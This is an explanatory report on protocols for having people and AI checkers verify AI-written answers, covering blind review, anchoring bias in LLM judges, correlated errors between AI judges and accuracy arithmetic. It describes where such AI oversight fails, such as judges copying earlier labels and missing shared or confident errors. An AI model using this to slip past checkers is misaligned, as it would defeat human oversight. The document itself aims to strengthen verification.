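In the ten datasets, when a person and the AI disagreed, the AI was right about 62% of the time. The second person also settled about 62% of the disagreements correctly, so always siding with the AI would have worked just as well. These datasets support the tree as a better way to involve people, but they don't show that involving people improves accuracy.

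### A protocol for checking 1,000 answers

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 AI-written answers and wants a person and a separate AI checker to mark each one right or wrong. The protocol below builds on the confirmation tree and adds safeguards from the forensic cases. Steps are labelled "direct" if researchers have tested them on a similar task, and "analogy" if the support comes from a different kind of work.

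| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seal the input | Software locks the original question, answer and sources | Analogy with edited police photographs |
| 2. Record the human verdict | A reviewer marks the answer before seeing any other verdict | Direct, for combining independent verdicts |
| 3. Run the AI checker | The checker gets the sealed material without the reviewer's verdict | Direct |
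| 4. Compare | Software accepts matching verdicts and sets disputes aside | Direct, from reanalysed data |
| 5. Get a second blind review | Another reviewer judges the disputes without seeing either verdict | Direct for the tie-break, analogy with firearms work for hiding the human verdict |
| 6. Log changes | Software keeps the first verdicts and records who changed what, and why | Analogy with linear sequential unmasking |
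| 7. Seed known answers | A coordinator mixes in items that experts have already checked | Analogy with blind proficiency tests |

No one appears to have tested the whole sequence.

The software can seal the input by storing a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This lets the organisation repeat a check on identical material, though it doesn't improve the material itself. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), AI judges scored other models' descriptions of video clips. The researchers found that the judges' instructions included expected scores, which human raters had never received. Because the researchers had locked the scoring rules and kept the descriptions unchanged, they could remove only the expected scores and have the same judges rescore everything.

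The human reviewer and the AI checker can work in either order, or at the same time, as long as neither sees the other's verdict. If reviewers need background that might bias them, a coordinator can release it in the order LSU-E recommends. Hiding the AI's verdict until the batch is complete removes one reason for reviewers to enter token first answers.

The evidence for hiding the human verdict from the AI is fairly strong. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 rechecked 441 items from a system that monitors messaging campaigns for rule violations. A smaller model had already classified the items, and people had supplied the correct labels. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the smaller model's errors when it did not see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. In a second test, the researchers attached wrong labels to items that the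 smaller model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 items it had judged correctly without a label.

Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier result prevented the loss of accuracy in the second test but did not reduce the bias in a separate scoring task. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so the rates may be different now, but leaving the verdict out takes no extra work.

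Adding more AI checkers would be a poor substitute for the human reviewer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. They express the loss of information as an effective number of judges:

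effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, the three models provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Shi and colleagues similarly found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models but only 0.41 between those of people and models.

It is less clear whether the checker should come from a different developer than the model that wrote the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between developers as within one. Choosing another developer is still a sensible precaution.

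A second reviewer who receives only disputed answers can infer that the first two judges disagreed, and may start looking for a flaw in every answer. The coordinator should therefore mix in some answers on which the first two judges agreed, much as the FBI varied what it sent to blind verifiers. Reviewing these agreed answers may also reveal errors that the person and the AI share.

The strongest reviewer should usually go second. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, the weakest third of people did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice when the second reviewer came from the strongest third, but one point worse when the second reviewer came from the weakest third. This order also saves the best reviewer's time for disputes.

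*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends creating the known-answer items by establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified copy and introducing one known error into another copy. An organisation could give the correct version to some reviewers and the altered version to others to measure both false alarms and missed errors. Asking reviewers how sure they are is not a good substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent as it wrote code, and they were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

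### The arithmetic

Suppose the reviewer judges 80% of the answers correctly and the AI checker 88%. These rates are close to those in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, where a majority vote of raters was right 80.6% of the time and the AI 87.7%. Single raters did worse than the majority vote, so 80% assumes a fairly good reviewer.

Let h be the reviewer's accuracy and a the AI's. If all errors are independent and the second reviewer is as good as the first, then, as the two papers on the confirmation tree show,

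accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

and

human readings per answer = 1 + h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a.

With h = 0.80 and a = 0.88, accuracy is 92.2% for 1.27 readings per answer. The table also shows what happens if the reviewer and the AI are wrong together on 80 of the 1,000 answers, with the same individual accuracies:

| | Independent errors | 80 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 704 | 760 |
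| Both wrong | 24 | 80 |
| Disputes | 272 | 160 |
| Disputes settled correctly (80%) | 218 | 128 |
| **Final verdicts right** | **922** | **888** |
| Human readings | 1,272 | 1,160 |
| Agreed verdicts that are wrong | 3.3% | 9.5% |

Now suppose the reviewer sees the AI's verdict first, and accepts 95% of its right verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones. Accuracy is then

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.40 = 88.4%.

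The protocol therefore beats advice by almost four percentage points when errors are independent, but with 80 shared errors its accuracy falls to 88.8% and the advantage nearly disappears.

The assumption of 80 shared errors is realistic. It implies a correlation of 0.43 between the reviewer's errors and the AI's, close to the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured. But the comparison is a little unfair to the protocol, because shared errors would also make advice less effective. If the reviewer's errors were independent of the AI's, accepting 95% of the AI's correct verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones would mean switching to the AI's verdict in 75% of the disputes in which it was right and half of those in which it was wrong. With 80 shared errors, the same switching rates would give an accuracy of 87.0%, which is 1.8 points below the protocol's.

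Its advantage over the AI alone would be only 0.8 points and would require 1,160 human readings. Always siding with the AI would settle 65% of the disputes correctly if errors were independent and 75% if the first two judges shared 80 errors, so the second reviewer has to do better than that to improve on the AI. The assumed 80% is enough, but the 62% in Berger and colleagues' datasets would not be. Disputed answers are probably harder than average, so a reviewer who is right about 80% of all answers may well do worse on the disputes.

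Known-answer items can show which situation the organisation is in. Among 100 of them, the reviewer and the AI should be wrong together on two or three if their errors are independent, and on about eight if they share errors at the higher rate. The number of disputes provides another estimate. With only two possible verdicts,

shared error rate = (reviewer's error rate + AI's error rate − dispute rate) / 2.

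If two judges have error rates of 20% and 12% on the known-answer items and disagree on 16% of the real answers, both are wrong on about 8% of the real answers. This estimate depends on how well the known-answer items match the real ones. If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, both judges will look more accurate than they are, and the estimate will be too low.

### When a lighter protocol is enough

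An organisation can reduce the number of human readings by sending people only the answers on which the AI is unsure. This worked for Jain and colleagues, who used about 5.5 ratings for each uncertain sentence, or roughly 0.8 per sentence over the whole set, compared with 1.16 to 1.27 readings in the full protocol.

This approach works only if the AI's confidence is low on the items it gets wrong and people do better on those items. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two judges alone. An organisation should therefore test its routing rule on items with known answers before relying on it.

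People may add little when the AI is much better at the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini was right 68.9% of the time and groups of people were right 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy to just 69.3%. Showing people the AI's two best answers helped them on the items where the AI was least confident, but mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions.

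The formula for the confirmation tree gives a rough limit. With independent errors, two equally good reviewers improve on the AI alone only if

a / (1 − a) < [h / (1 − h)]².

The AI's accuracy has to be below 94% if reviewers are right 80% of the time, and below about 84% if they are right 70% of the time. Shared errors lower both limits.

If known-answer items show that the AI checker is above the limit, and no law requires a person to approve each verdict, the organisation can let the AI decide and have people audit a random sample. The sample should include verdicts on which the AI was confident, since auditors who saw only the uncertain ones would never catch its confident mistakes. The auditors should record their own verdicts before seeing the AI's. If they find no errors in 100 verdicts, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and higher if the auditors tend to miss the same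 errors as the AI.

An audit is also enough where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse. Where approving a wrong answer could do serious harm, the organisation can keep the full protocol and lower the AI checker's threshold for flagging answers. At the extreme, the AI flags everything, and an answer passes only if two people independently approve it. This would catch more wrong answers but also reject more correct ones, and each answer would need up to two human readings.
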